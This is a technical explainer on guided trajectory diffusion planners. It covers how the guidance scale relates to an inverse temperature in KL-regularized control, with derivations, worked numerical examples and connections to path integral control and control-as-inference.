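# The guidance scale in trajectory diffusion planners as an inverse temperature: imitation, optimization and agency

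## What is a guided trajectory diffusion model, and what does its guidance scale do?

A trajectory diffusion model is a neural network that generates whole stretches of behaviour, such as the positions a walking robot will pass through over the next second and the motor commands that take it there. Like the diffusion models that turn text into pictures, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until the result resembles its training data. Engineers use these models as planners. The model generates a plan from the robot's current state, the robot carries out the beginning of the plan, and the model generates a new one.

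On its own, a trajectory diffusion model produces plans that imitate the behaviour recorded in its training data, including clumsy episodes. To get plans better than the typical recording, engineers add a second network, the guide, which estimates from a partly denoised plan how much reward the finished plan would collect. At each denoising step, the planner shifts the plan slightly in the direction that raises this estimate. The guidance scale sets the size of the shift. At zero the planner only imitates, and larger values push the plan harder toward reward, so the scale seems to run from imitation to optimization.

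The usual setting is offline reinforcement learning, in which a system must learn good behaviour from a fixed log of past episodes without trying anything out. Each episode is a trajectory, τ, and the total reward it collected is its return, R(τ). *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) brought diffusion models into this setting with a system called Diffuser. Earlier planners learned a simulator of the environment and handed it to a separate optimization routine. The resulting plans tended to exploit the simulator's mistakes, so they looked good only inside the simulator. Diffuser builds most of the planning into the generative model, so that making a plan is almost the same as sampling from the model.

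### From noise to data

Training begins by spoiling data. Take a data point x₀, shrink it a little and add Gaussian noise:

xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + σₜ·z, where z is standard Gaussian noise.

As t grows, aₜ falls or σₜ rises, until almost nothing of x₀ is left. The noisy points at noise level t have distribution pₜ. The score at that level is the gradient of the log density, ∇ log pₜ(x), which at every point x points toward higher probability density.

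The score matters because it also tells the sampler how to denoise. In lecture notes from July 2026, Jianfeng Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the identity that connects the two:

∇ log pₜ(x) = (aₜ·E[x₀ | xₜ = x] − x) / σₜ²

The expectation is the best guess at the clean data point given the noisy one, so the arrow points from the noisy point toward a scaled-down version of that guess.

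Suppose a robot has to get round a pillar, and the recorded demonstrators passed it on the left half the time and on the right half the time. We reduce each plan to one number, −1 for left and +1 for right, and add noise without shrinking that number. Consider a noisy value of 0.5. If the noise has variance 1, the probability that this point began as +1 is 73 per cent, the best guess at the clean value is 0.46, and the score is about −0.04, which is almost no pull. If the noise has variance 0.1, the point almost certainly began as +1 and the score is about 5, a strong pull to the right. The choice of side is therefore still open early in denoising, when the noise is large, but is settled by the end.

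A network can learn the score without anyone computing pₜ. Engineers add known noise to a data point and train the network to predict that noise from the result. Averaged over all the clean points that could have produced a given noisy one, the noise equals −σₜ times the score. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) built their sampler in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* on this kind of noise prediction, and Diffuser uses the same training objective. To generate a sample, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly steps in the direction of the score and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

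The fresh noise keeps the method a sampler. Jianfeng Lu points out that when two peaks are equally high, an optimizer may return either and be correct, whereas a sampler has to visit both with the right frequencies. In the pillar example, the sampler must produce a path to the left half the time.

### Diffuser's plan and the loop around it

In Diffuser, each data point is a plan. Janner and colleagues represent it as a two-dimensional array with one column for each time step of the planning horizon, with the state stacked on top of the action. The time steps, which mark time in the world, are therefore separate from the denoising steps, which mark how much noise remains in the whole array.

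The network denoises all the columns together instead of predicting them from left to right, because a sensible next move often depends on where the plan has to end up. Each denoising step only brings neighbouring columns into agreement, but many steps spread the agreement along the plan. The model can also join pieces of different recordings. Trained only on straight paths, Diffuser produced V-shaped ones by switching from one line to another where they crossed. Its behaviour prior p(τ), the distribution over trajectories it has learned, therefore covers some plans that no demonstrator carried out.

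The guide, J, is a separate network trained on noisy plans from the same log to predict the return that each clean trajectory earned.

1. Observe the current state and fill an array of the plan's shape with Gaussian noise.
2. Give the array to the diffusion model, which returns μ, the mean of a slightly cleaner plan. A schedule chosen in advance supplies the variance Σ for this step.
3. Compute the gradient of the guide at μ, multiply it by Σ and by the guidance scale, and add it to the mean. Draw the next array from a Gaussian centred there: N(μ + αΣ∇J(μ), Σ).
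4. Overwrite the first state in the array with the state the robot is really in.
5. Go back to step 2 until no denoising steps remain.
6. Execute the first action of the finished plan, throw the rest away, observe the new state and start again.

The overwriting in step 4 comes from inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture around known pixels. Without the overwriting, the plan could begin anywhere. Janner and colleagues write α for the guidance scale in step 3, but this report uses s from here on because α means something else in a closely related paper.

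### Why the shift has the form it has

The expression in step 3 comes from classifier guidance, a method for generating images of a chosen class, such as corgis. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier on noisy images and used the gradient of its log probability, ∇ log p(y|x), to steer the sampler toward the class label y.

Each unguided denoising step draws x from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance Σ. Suppose one wants to reweight the candidates for that single step by exp(s·J(x)), so that candidates the guide rates highly become more likely. Over a short enough distance J is nearly a straight line with slope g = ∇J(μ). Adding a straight line to the log of a Gaussian and completing the square gives another Gaussian:

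log N(x; μ, Σ) + s·g·(x − μ) = log N(x; μ + sΣg, Σ) + constant

The variance doesn't change, and the mean moves by sΣg, as in step 3. The approximation is good when the guide's gradient changes little across the width of the step, so it improves when sampling is divided into more steps. Because the shift is proportional to Σ, the same scale moves the mean a lot while the plan is mostly noise and only a little near the end of sampling.

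For a classifier, J is log p(y|x), so multiplying it by s raises the probability to the power s. Dhariwal and Nichol interpret their scale as an exponent that sharpens the classifier. In theory, s = 1 targets the images of the chosen class. But with a model trained without labels, it produced pictures that did not look like members of the class, though the classifier gave that class a probability of around 50 per cent. At s = 10, the pictures did resemble the class, and FID, a measure of distance from real images, fell from 33.0 to 12.0. Precision, which tracks the realism of single images, rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall, which tracks variety, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. *Generative Models* (2026) still lists scales above 1 as typical.

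Janner and colleagues applied the method to control by replacing the class label with a fictitious label, "optimal", which each time step receives with probability exp(reward). The log probability that a whole trajectory is optimal is then its return, so the gradient of return replaces the gradient of the classifier. Their derivation has no adjustable scale and in effect fixes s at 1. The scale appears only in the algorithm, and they set it to 0.1 in most of their experiments.

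### What happens at zero

When s is 0, the guide has no effect and step 3 becomes an ordinary denoising step. The planner then samples from the behaviour prior, restricted to plans that begin in the current state. Janner and colleagues used this setting in one of their block-stacking tasks, where a robot arm builds as tall a tower as it can. They trained the model on 10,000 demonstrations by PDDLStream, a conventional planning program, and used unguided sampling to imitate that program. The planner imitated it imperfectly but still built towers, because the demonstrations showed tower building. A scale of zero removes the push toward higher return, but the planner can still reproduce goal-directed behaviour from its training data.

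A planner can also be given a goal without a return guide. In Diffuser's maze experiments, overwriting fixes the first and last states of the plan, and the model fills in a route between them. The planner reliably reaches the goal location, even though the recordings it learned from show a controller wandering between randomly chosen points.

Replanning makes the imitation less faithful in one respect. Each new plan depends only on the current state, so a planner trained on logs from a skilled walker and a mediocre one can follow the first for one step and the second for the next, producing a sequence of movements that neither walker made.

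### Guidance without a guide

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to steer that needs no second network. They train one diffusion model in two roles. Most of the time it sees the condition y (a class label, or in planning a return), and some of the time a blank takes the place of y. The network thus learns to predict noise both with the condition and without it. At sampling time the two predictions go into a weighted mixture:

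ε̂ = ε(x) + w·[ε(x, y) − ε(x)]

By Bayes' rule, the difference in the brackets is, up to a factor, the gradient of log p(y|x), so the mixture has the same effect as classifier guidance. This is only approximately true for trained networks. Ho and Salimans note that the difference between two learned predictions need not be the gradient of any classifier.

The best-known planner of this type is Decision Diffuser, which *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced as an alternative to Diffuser. The model generates only states, and a small separate network predicts the action that leads from one state to the next. The model is conditioned on the trajectory's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ajay and colleagues dropped this condition a quarter of the time during training and set it to 1, the maximum, during planning.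 They chose a guidance scale w between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the task.

In the formula above, w = 0 gives the unconditional model and w = 1 the plain conditional one. Values above 1 extrapolate past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one. Luo's *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) and Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues' *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024) use the same convention. Ho and Salimans instead write the mixture as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so their w = 0 is already the conditional model. Papers as recent as *Pronunciation Editing for Finnish Speech using Phonetic Posteriorgrams* (2025) follow them. Adding one to a weight in their form converts it to the form used here, so 0.5 becomes 1.5. A reader who misses this shift will mistake a planner run at their w = 0,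 which conditions fully on high return, for one that only imitates.

The weight w and the scale s are not interchangeable either. A weight of 1 always means "plans like those that earned the stated return", whereas the effect of a scale of 1 depends on the units of reward, because counting rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies the guide's gradient by a hundred. The tuning ranges reflect this. In its comparison of steering methods, *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) searched gradient scales from 0.001 to 10, separately for each task. It also included a method that uses neither w nor s, but draws a batch of unguided plans and picks among them.

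### Three numbers called temperature

In physics, a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). As T rises, the probability spreads from the lowest-energy states to higher-energy ones. Papers on guided diffusion use "temperature" for three different numbers.

The inverse temperature β is an exponent. Treat negative return as energy, take the behaviour prior as the starting point, and the result is the tilted distribution:

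q_β(τ) ∝ p(τ)·exp(βR(τ))

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the term in this sense. The same distribution also solves a control problem that weighs return against departure from the prior. Suppose passing the pillar on the right earns a return of 1 and passing it on the left earns 0. The robot goes right half the time with β = 0, 88 per cent of the time with β = 2, and more than 99 per cent of the time with β = 5. The exponent describes how often each plan should occur, but not how to generate plans in those proportions.

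The guidance scale s is the number by which the sampling procedure multiplies the guide's gradient at each step. It came to be described in terms of temperature because guidance, like lowering the temperature, improves quality but reduces variety. Ho and Salimans introduce guidance as a relative of low-temperature sampling. Lu and colleagues train the guide with an inverse temperature β, and when they later steer the colours of generated images, they vary a separate scale s on the trained guide's gradient.

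Decision Diffuser adds a multiplier α that scales the variance of the fresh noise at every denoising step and, in the pseudocode, the variance of the starting noise too. Ajay and colleagues call this low-temperature sampling. Langevin dynamics, a simpler sampler that follows the gradient of log density while adding noise, partly justifies the name. Multiplying its noise variance by α makes it converge to a density proportional to p^(1/α), which is cooling in the physical sense when α is below 1. The relation holds only loosely for a diffusion sampler, because it never converges at any one noise level.

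Even where shrinking the noise does act as cooling, it favours probable plans regardless of their reward. In the pillar example, left and right are equally common, so by symmetry shrinking the noise leaves the split even. With no noise at all, including at the start, the sampler begins at 0 and stays there, and 0 is the plan that runs into the pillar.

The experiments partly fit that picture. On one locomotion task, a hopping robot, Ajay and colleagues report scores of 104.3 with no noise, 111.8 with half the usual variance and 107.1 with all of it. Removing the noise entirely clearly lowers the score. It is less clear that halving the variance helps, since the full-noise score has an uncertainty of 3.5 and the comparison covers a single task. For images, according to Ho and Salimans, reducing the noise variance produces blurry, low-quality pictures.

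The symbols make confusion easy, as the same letter can stand for unrelated things.

| Work | Symbol | What it controls | Neutral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | β | exponent on negative energy (return) | 0 |
| Janner and colleagues | α | multiplier on the guide's gradient | 0 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol | s | multiplier on the classifier's gradient | 0 |
| Ajay and colleagues | ω | weight on the conditional prediction | 0 (unconditional) |
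| Ho and Salimans | w | the same weight, minus one | −1 (unconditional) |
| Ajay and colleagues | α | multiplier on the variance of sampling noise | 1 |

Setting the noise multiplier aside, the multiplier s on the guide's gradient may not be the same as the exponent β on return. In a single denoising step, shifting the mean by sΣ∇J reweights the candidates by exp(s·J). At the last step the noise is gone and J estimates the return itself, so s can be treated as β. But at many earlier steps the guide's input is mostly noise, and J can at best estimate an average over the clean plans that might emerge. Lu and colleagues show that this kind of average differs from what an exact tilt requires at every noise level above zero. Setting s = 2 on a planner in front of the pillar therefore may not make the robot go right 88 times in 100.

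## Why does weighting trajectories by exponentiated return solve a control problem?

In a control problem, one has to choose how a system behaves so that it collects as much reward as possible, after subtracting whatever the behaviour costs. For a guided planner, the choice is a probability distribution q over trajectories, and the cost depends on how far q departs from the behaviour prior p. The KL divergence measures that departure:

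KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(τ) − log p(τ)]

E_q stands for an average over trajectories that follow q, and with natural logarithms the result is in nats. The divergence is zero when q equals p, positive for every other q, and infinite if q gives any probability to trajectories outside the support of p. KL-regularized control looks for the q that maximizes

J(q) = E_q[R(τ)] − (1/β)·KL(q‖p)

The factor 1/β is the penalty, in units of return, for each nat of departure from the prior. The solution is the tilted distribution q_β for almost any prior and return function.

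### The derivation

Write Z(β) for the average of exp(βR) under the prior. Dividing by Z(β) makes the tilted probabilities add up to one:

q_β(τ) = p(τ)·exp(βR(τ)) / Z(β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the return:

βR(τ) = log q_β(τ) − log p(τ) + log Z(β)

Now substitute this into J. The terms in log p cancel, leaving

J(q) = (1/β)·log Z(β) − (1/β)·KL(q‖q_β)

The first term does not depend on q. The second can only lower the total and is zero only when q equals q_β, so q_β is the unique maximizer and the best achievable value is (1/β)·log Z(β). Jianfeng Lu proves the result this way in the lecture notes on diffusion models. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which concerns language models, uses the same algebra to show that any other distribution q falls short of the best value by exactly (1/β)·KL(q‖q_β).

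The exponential comes from the logarithm in the penalty. At the best q, moving a small amount of probability from one trajectory to another cannot improve the objective, so R(τ) − (1/β)·log(q(τ)/p(τ)) must be the same for every trajectory in the support. The log of q/p therefore increases linearly with return, and q/p itself increases exponentially. A different penalty would give a different reweighting rule.

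The proof needs β to be positive and Z(β) to be finite, but the return does not have to be smooth or a sum over time steps. The proof also allows q to be any distribution over trajectories, which assumes that the planner controls everything that happens in them. In a random environment, it doesn't. Lu and colleagues use a version for single actions. In each state, they maximize the estimated future reward of the next action minus a KL penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, and the solution is again the recorded distribution times an exponential.

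### Three trajectories

Suppose a planner's prior covers only three trajectories. A poor one with return 0 has probability 0.90, a decent one with return 1 has probability 0.09, and an excellent one with return 2 has probability 0.01.

At β = 2, the weights exp(βR) are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546, which sum to Z = 2.111. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259, so the mean return is 0.83. Since log(q_β/p) equals βR − log Z for each trajectory, the divergence is β times the mean return, minus log Z, or 1.665 − 0.747 = 0.92 nats. The same steps produce the other rows.

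| β | Probability of return 0 | Probability of return 1 | Probability of return 2 | Mean return | Variance of return | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 1.94 | 0.07 | 4.22 |

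A planner that always chose the excellent trajectory would have a KL divergence from the prior of ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats. No tilt toward return can produce a larger divergence, and β = 5 already comes close to this maximum.

The table also provides a check on the derivation. At β = 2, the tilted distribution scores 0.83 − 0.92/2 = 0.37, which matches (1/2)·log Z. Pure imitation has no penalty, so it scores the prior's mean return, 0.11. Always choosing the excellent trajectory scores 2 − 4.61/2 = −0.30, which is worse than imitation because, at this β, the penalty for departing from the prior outweighs the gain in return.

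### Why return never falls as β rises

Raise β by a tiny amount δ. Each trajectory's probability is then multiplied by exp(δR) and rescaled, which comes to a factor of about 1 + δ·(R − mean return). Trajectories with above-average returns gain probability, and those below average lose it. The mean return goes up by δ times the average of R·(R − mean return), and that average is the variance of the return. In symbols,

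dE[R]/dβ = Var(R)

where the mean and the variance both refer to q_β. A variance cannot be negative, so the mean return cannot fall. It stands still only if all the trajectories in the support have the same return, in which case the tilt has nothing to favour.

The corresponding rule for the divergence follows from log Z. Its first derivative with respect to β is the mean return, and its second derivative is the variance. Differentiating KL = β·E[R] − log Z therefore gives

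dKL/dβ = E[R] + β·Var(R) − E[R] = β·Var(R)

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives both identities for a distribution over actions, and the same algebra applies to trajectories. In the example, the variance reaches its maximum of about 0.68 at a β slightly above 2. The mean return rises fastest there, when the three trajectories are about equally likely, and more slowly once the excellent one dominates.

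Dividing the second identity by the first gives dKL/dE[R] = β, so the inverse temperature is the rate at which the KL divergence grows with mean return, in nats per unit. Moving from β = 0 to β = 1 adds 0.21 to the mean return and 0.12 nats to the divergence. Moving from β = 3 to β = 5 adds 0.47 to the mean return and 1.73 nats to the divergence, or about 3.7 nats per unit.

No distribution has a higher mean return than q_β without also diverging further from the prior. If some q did, it would have a higher J, which the derivation rules out. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) states the same result for language models, where varying β traces the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference model.

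The guarantee applies only to the function in the exponent. If that function is a learned estimate R̂ of the true return R, raising β never lowers the mean of R̂, but the mean of R changes at a rate equal to the covariance of R and R̂ under q_β. If R̂ is wrong enough among the trajectories that q_β favours, this covariance is negative and raising β further lowers the mean true return.

### The units of β

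The effect of β, like that of the guidance scale, depends on the units of reward. The exponent βR must be a pure number, so β has units of 1/return. If a designer doubles every reward and leaves β at 1, the three returns become 0, 2 and 4, and the planner follows the β = 2 row of the table instead of the β = 1 row. Adding a constant to every return does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which Z cancels.

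Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the conversion from three assumptions about the cost of changing behaviour: it depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive changes, and is higher for less probable outcomes. The cost must then equal −(1/β)·log probability, where β converts information into dollars, time or another measure of effort. They compare setting a coin to heads, closing a door and turning a train round. If both positions are equally likely at the start, each change fixes one bit, but turning the train takes far more work.

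Even if returns were measured in the same units, β would not be comparable across tasks. The odds between two trajectories are their prior odds multiplied by exp(β times the difference in return), so the β needed to make a trajectory likely also depends on its prior probability. Suppose the excellent trajectory in the example had a prior probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, with the poor trajectory taking up the difference. At β = 5, the planner would then choose the excellent trajectory about 0.15 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent.

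The divergence in nats is a better basis for comparison because rescaling the rewards and adjusting β to match leaves it unchanged. However, its maximum depends on the task. The 4.2 nats in the table is close to the maximum for that task, but if the prior gave the best trajectory a probability of one in a million, the maximum would be 13.8 nats and 4.2 would be a modest departure from the prior.

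### Controllers that pay to interfere

The mathematics predates diffusion models. Kappen's 2005 paper *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* considers a system pushed by both a controller and random noise, such as a particle in a fluid. The cost is the square of the controller's push plus a penalty for ending up in bad places. If the noise and control costs are suitably matched, the lowest expected cost is −λ times the logarithm of the average of exp(−cost/λ) over uncontrolled paths. Kappen credits the logarithmic trick to Schrödinger and its first use in control to Fleming.

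λ acts as a temperature, and the strength of the noise and the penalty on control together determine its value. The theory requires this penalty to be low in directions where the noise is strong. In a diffusion planner, by contrast, an engineer chooses the value of β.

Kappen's method, known as path integral control, also gives a way to choose actions. It simulates many paths with no control, weights each by the exponential of its negative cost over λ, and pushes in the direction of the weighted average of the paths' first random kicks. In one example, a particle approaches a wall with two narrow slits. While the wall is far away, the best controller steers toward the midpoint between the slits, since noise may well carry the particle to one of them. It chooses a slit only near the wall, whereas a controller that ignored the noise would choose one from the start. Work on path integral control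 continues, including *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026).

Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) includes the KL penalty in the control problem itself. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next state and minimizes the expected loss plus the KL divergence from the passive dynamics, which are the probabilities without control. Suppose a fair coin has a loss of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving it alone gives an expected loss of 0.5, and forcing tails every time gives a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The total is lowest, at 0.38, when heads comes up 27 per cent of the time. These probabilities are the tilted distribution with β = 1 and return equal to minus the loss.

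With many steps, the best next-state probabilities are the passive ones multiplied by each next state's desirability z and rescaled to add up to one. The desirability of a state is the average of exp(−total future cost) over passive paths that start there, which is the normalizer Z computed for that state. Tilting whole trajectories therefore produces the same behaviour as tilting one step at a time, as long as the controller can reshape every transition. The equation for z is linear, which makes it much easier to solve than the usual equations of optimal control.

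Todorov used this to find shortest paths on a map of the internet with 190,914 routers. He multiplied the cost of every step by a factor ρ, which corresponds to β. At ρ = 40, dividing the answers by ρ and rounding down gave every path length correctly, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming. Much larger values of ρ caused numerical problems because exp(−ρ) became too small for the computer to represent.

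Few real controllers can set transition probabilities at will. A repair crew, for example, has a short list of possible actions. Todorov approximates such a problem with one in which theaforementioned probabilities can be set freely, solves it, and takes the closest available action. On a machine-repair problem, this did 0.9 per cent worse than the optimum, whereas acting at random did 64 per cent worse. The result is encouraging, but it covers one small problem, and Todorov had no general bound on the error.

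Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) give the form closest to a trajectory planner in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*. They apply the divergence to whole trajectories, so the solution is the uncontrolled distribution times the exponential of negative cost. In their example, the controller has to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The optimal solution moves the first block left or right with equal probability, because both routes are equally good. But an exact calculation for four blocks and six positions over eleven steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory, so they used approximations for larger problems.

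### The optimality variable

The fictitious label "optimal" in Diffuser's derivation comes from a tradition that treats control as inference, the task of working out what probably happened given some evidence. According to *What is value*, early work by Cooper and by Shachter had already replaced reward with an artificial random variable, so that seeking reward became seeking a likely observation. The standard modern account comes from Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine writes the label as a variable Oₜ, which equals 1 with probability exp(reward) and 0 otherwise. If the labels are independent once the trajectory is known, all of them equal 1 with probability exp(R(τ)). Bayes' rule then says how likely each trajectory is, given that all its steps were optimal:

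p(τ | all steps optimal) ∝ p(τ)·exp(R(τ))

This is the tilted distribution at β = 1. For other values of β, the weight is exp(β·reward). Levine points out that including β adds no generality, since one can always multiply the rewards by β instead.

The construction rests on several assumptions. The exponentiated reward serves as a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. Levine therefore subtracts the largest possible reward from the reward at every step, which changes the returns of all plans of equal length by the same constant and leaves the result unchanged. Rewards add up along a trajectory because the optimality labels are assumed to be independent. The exponential is a modelling choice, which Levine admits may look arbitrary at first. Nobody observes the optimality labels; the data contain rewards, and the "evidence" that a trajectory was optimal is a way to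 turn those rewards into weights.

The word "optimal" is also too strong, because a trajectory can get this label without having the highest return. If we subtract 2 from the returns in the three-trajectory example, the trajectories get the label with probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1. A trajectory drawn from the prior gets it 16 per cent of the time. Conditioning on optimality then returns the worst of the three trajectories 74 per cent of the time, as in the β = 1 row.

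Read literally, the variable describes a rejection sampler, which draws a trajectory from the prior, keeps it with probability exp(β·(R − R_max)), where R_max is the highest return, and otherwise draws again. The kept trajectories follow q_β exactly. In the example, the sampler needs about 6 draws per kept trajectory at β = 1 and about 94 at β = 5. Under a prior over long plans, excellent plans may be extremely rare, and the sampler then needs too many draws to be practical.

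By default, Levine assumes that all actions are equally likely beforehand, so in a deterministic environment the penalty favours randomness for its own sake. This approach is known as maximum entropy reinforcement learning. A diffusion planner such as Diffuser replaces the uniform prior with one learned from recorded behaviour, so the penalty favours trajectories that resemble the recordings.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) places Levine's framework in the line of Todorov's work and argues that the framework has a clear shortcoming as an account of reinforcement learning, the problem of learning to control an unknown system. The shortcoming concerns trial-and-error learning, where an agent should sometimes act to gain information. The objection is weaker here because a planner trained on a fixed log doesn't explore.

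### What the penalty stands for

Ortega and Braun explain why a decision-maker would stay near the prior, which the algebra leaves open. Their decision-maker starts with habitual behaviour p and improves on it, but has limited resources for working out what to do. The parameter β measures those resources, so a decision-maker with a small β stays close to habit. The optimal value (1/β)·log Z is then what the whole situation is worth after subtracting a penalty for deliberation. At β = 5 in the example, the mean return is 1.94, the penalty is 4.22/5 = 0.84, and the situation is worth 1.09.

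Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, build on Todorov's model to give a similar account of the brain. They treat the penalty as one for overriding a default policy, measured in the same units as reward. They use it to explain habits and the effort people feel when they resist one.

The resource reading is only an analogy when applied to a diffusion planner. Multiplying the guide's gradient by 5 instead of 1 takes no extra computation, since the planner runs the same number of denoising steps. The reading fits the draw-and-discard sampler much better, because a larger β there requires more computation.

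Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a different answer for language models. Developers often fine-tune a language model to raise its score from a second model that predicts human preferences, minus a KL penalty for drifting from the original. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to always produce the highest-scoring text. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward, so the penalty does more than protect against errors in the score. They treat the original model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior, the belief that results from combining the two. Their β is a temperature, the reciprocal of the β used here, so their 0.1 corresponds to 10.

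They support the Bayesian reading by noting that maximizing reward without a divergence term makes text degenerate, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that the explicit penalty matters much in practice. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased the predicted reward at a given divergence but not the true reward, and it suggests that stopping training early has much the same effect. Both positions can be right, since the theorem describes the optimum and a real training run may stop well short of it.

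Korbak and colleagues have no Bayesian explanation for why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training on human feedback. The derivative identities partly explain this. For small β, the gain in mean return is about β·σ², where σ² is the variance of return under the prior, and the divergence is about β²σ²/2. The gain is therefore about σ·√(2·KL). If returns under the prior are normally distributed, the variance is the same at every β and the relation is exact. This explains the pattern for ideal tilted distributions, but not why a training run should stay close to them.

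Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and sampling from it as separate tasks. Fine-tuning handles the second by changing the model's weights. Other methods, such as guided diffusion, leave the weights unchanged and intervene during generation.

*Unifying Model Predictive Path Integral Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Diffusion Models* (Li and Chen, 2025) connects Diffuser's intervention to model predictive path integral control, a descendant of Kappen's method. This controller perturbs a control sequence at random, weights each perturbation by exp(return/temperature), and moves to the weighted average. Li and Chen rewrite this move as a step of size Σ/temperature along the gradient of a smoothed return, where Σ is the variance of the perturbations. Diffuser shifts its mean by sΣ∇J, so its guidance scale s corresponds to the inverse temperature. The gradients differ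 because Li and Chen's smoothed return is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, whereas Diffuser's guide is trained to predict the return itself.

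## When does the guidance scale equal the inverse temperature?

A denoising sampler needs the score of the tilted distribution at every noise level to sample from it. A guided planner uses the prior's score and adds s times the gradient of its guide. The guidance scale s therefore works as an inverse temperature β if the added term equals the difference between the two scores at every noise level and for every noisy plan. This holds in a few simple cases. In other cases, guidance with scale s produces different plans from sampling the tilted distribution at β = s, and the difference can be large.

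### Exact guidance

The difference between the scores follows from Bayes' rule. Let x₀ be a finished plan and xₜ a noisy version of it. Draw finished plans from the tilted distribution and add the usual noise, whose density is k(x | x₀). The noisy plans then have density

q_β,t(x) = ∫ k(x | x₀)·p(x₀)·exp(βR(x₀)) dx₀ / Z

The product k(x | x₀)·p(x₀) equals pₜ(x) times the probability density of x₀ given x. The integral is therefore an average over the finished plans that could emerge from x:

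q_β,t(x) = pₜ(x)·E[exp(βR(x₀)) | xₜ = x] / Z

Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

∇ log q_β,t(x) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log E[exp(βR(x₀)) | xₜ = x]

The last term is the exact guidance. Lu and colleagues prove this formula and point out that the return on finished plans determines this term at every noise level, so a designer cannot choose it separately. In *GLASS Flows*, Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat the same logarithm as the ideal guide for image generators, though estimating it takes heavy computation.

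The link between the score and the best guess at the clean plan gives the formula a simpler meaning. Subtracting the prior's score from the tilted one leaves

exact guidance = (aₜ/σₜ²)·(best guess under q_β − best guess under p)

In the pillar example, take a noisy value of 0 with noise variance 1. Under the prior, left (−1) and right (+1) are equally likely, so the best guess is 0. With β = 2 and a return of 1 for the right, the right has probability 0.88 and the best guess is 0.76, so the exact guidance is 0.76. At β = 4, the exact guidance is 0.96. It cannot exceed 1 at this noisy value, because no tilt can move the best guess past the right-hand path.

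### Multiplying the guide by s

Suppose an engineer has the exact guide for some β and multiplies its gradient by s. The noisy plan's density then has the factor

E[exp(βR) | xₜ]^s instead of E[exp(sβR) | xₜ]

Raising an average to the power s generally gives a different result from averaging the s-th powers. When s is above 1, the result is smaller unless every plan that could still emerge from xₜ has the same return. The two results agree at the end of denoising, when only one plan is left, but by then sampling has already determined most of that plan.

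Expanding the logarithm shows where they part:

log E[exp(βR) | xₜ] = β·E[R | xₜ] + (β²/2)·Var(R | xₜ) + …

Multiplying the guidance by s scales both terms by s, while replacing β with sβ scales the first by s and the second by s². The two operations agree to first order in β, so the guidance scale works well as an inverse temperature when β times the spread of the returns still possible is well below 1.

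The guidance scale equals the inverse temperature exactly, at any β, when the prior is Gaussian and the return is linear in the plan, R = c·x₀. Given xₜ, the finished plan x₀ is then Gaussian with a mean m(xₜ) and a variance Vₜ that does not depend on xₜ, so log E[exp(βR) | xₜ] = βc·m(xₜ) + β²c²Vₜ/2. Only the first term depends on xₜ, so the gradient with respect to xₜ is β times the gradient of the expected return, c·m(xₜ).

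In the pillar example, doubling the guidance for β = 2 does not give the guidance for β = 4. At a noisy value of 0, doubling gives 1.52, but β = 4 requires 0.96. The doubled guidance puts the best guess at 1.52, beyond every path in the data. At a noisy value of −2, where the plan leans firmly left, doubling gives 0.40, but β = 4 again requires 0.96. Multiplying by s therefore pushes too hard on undecided plans and too gently on plans that lean away from the reward.

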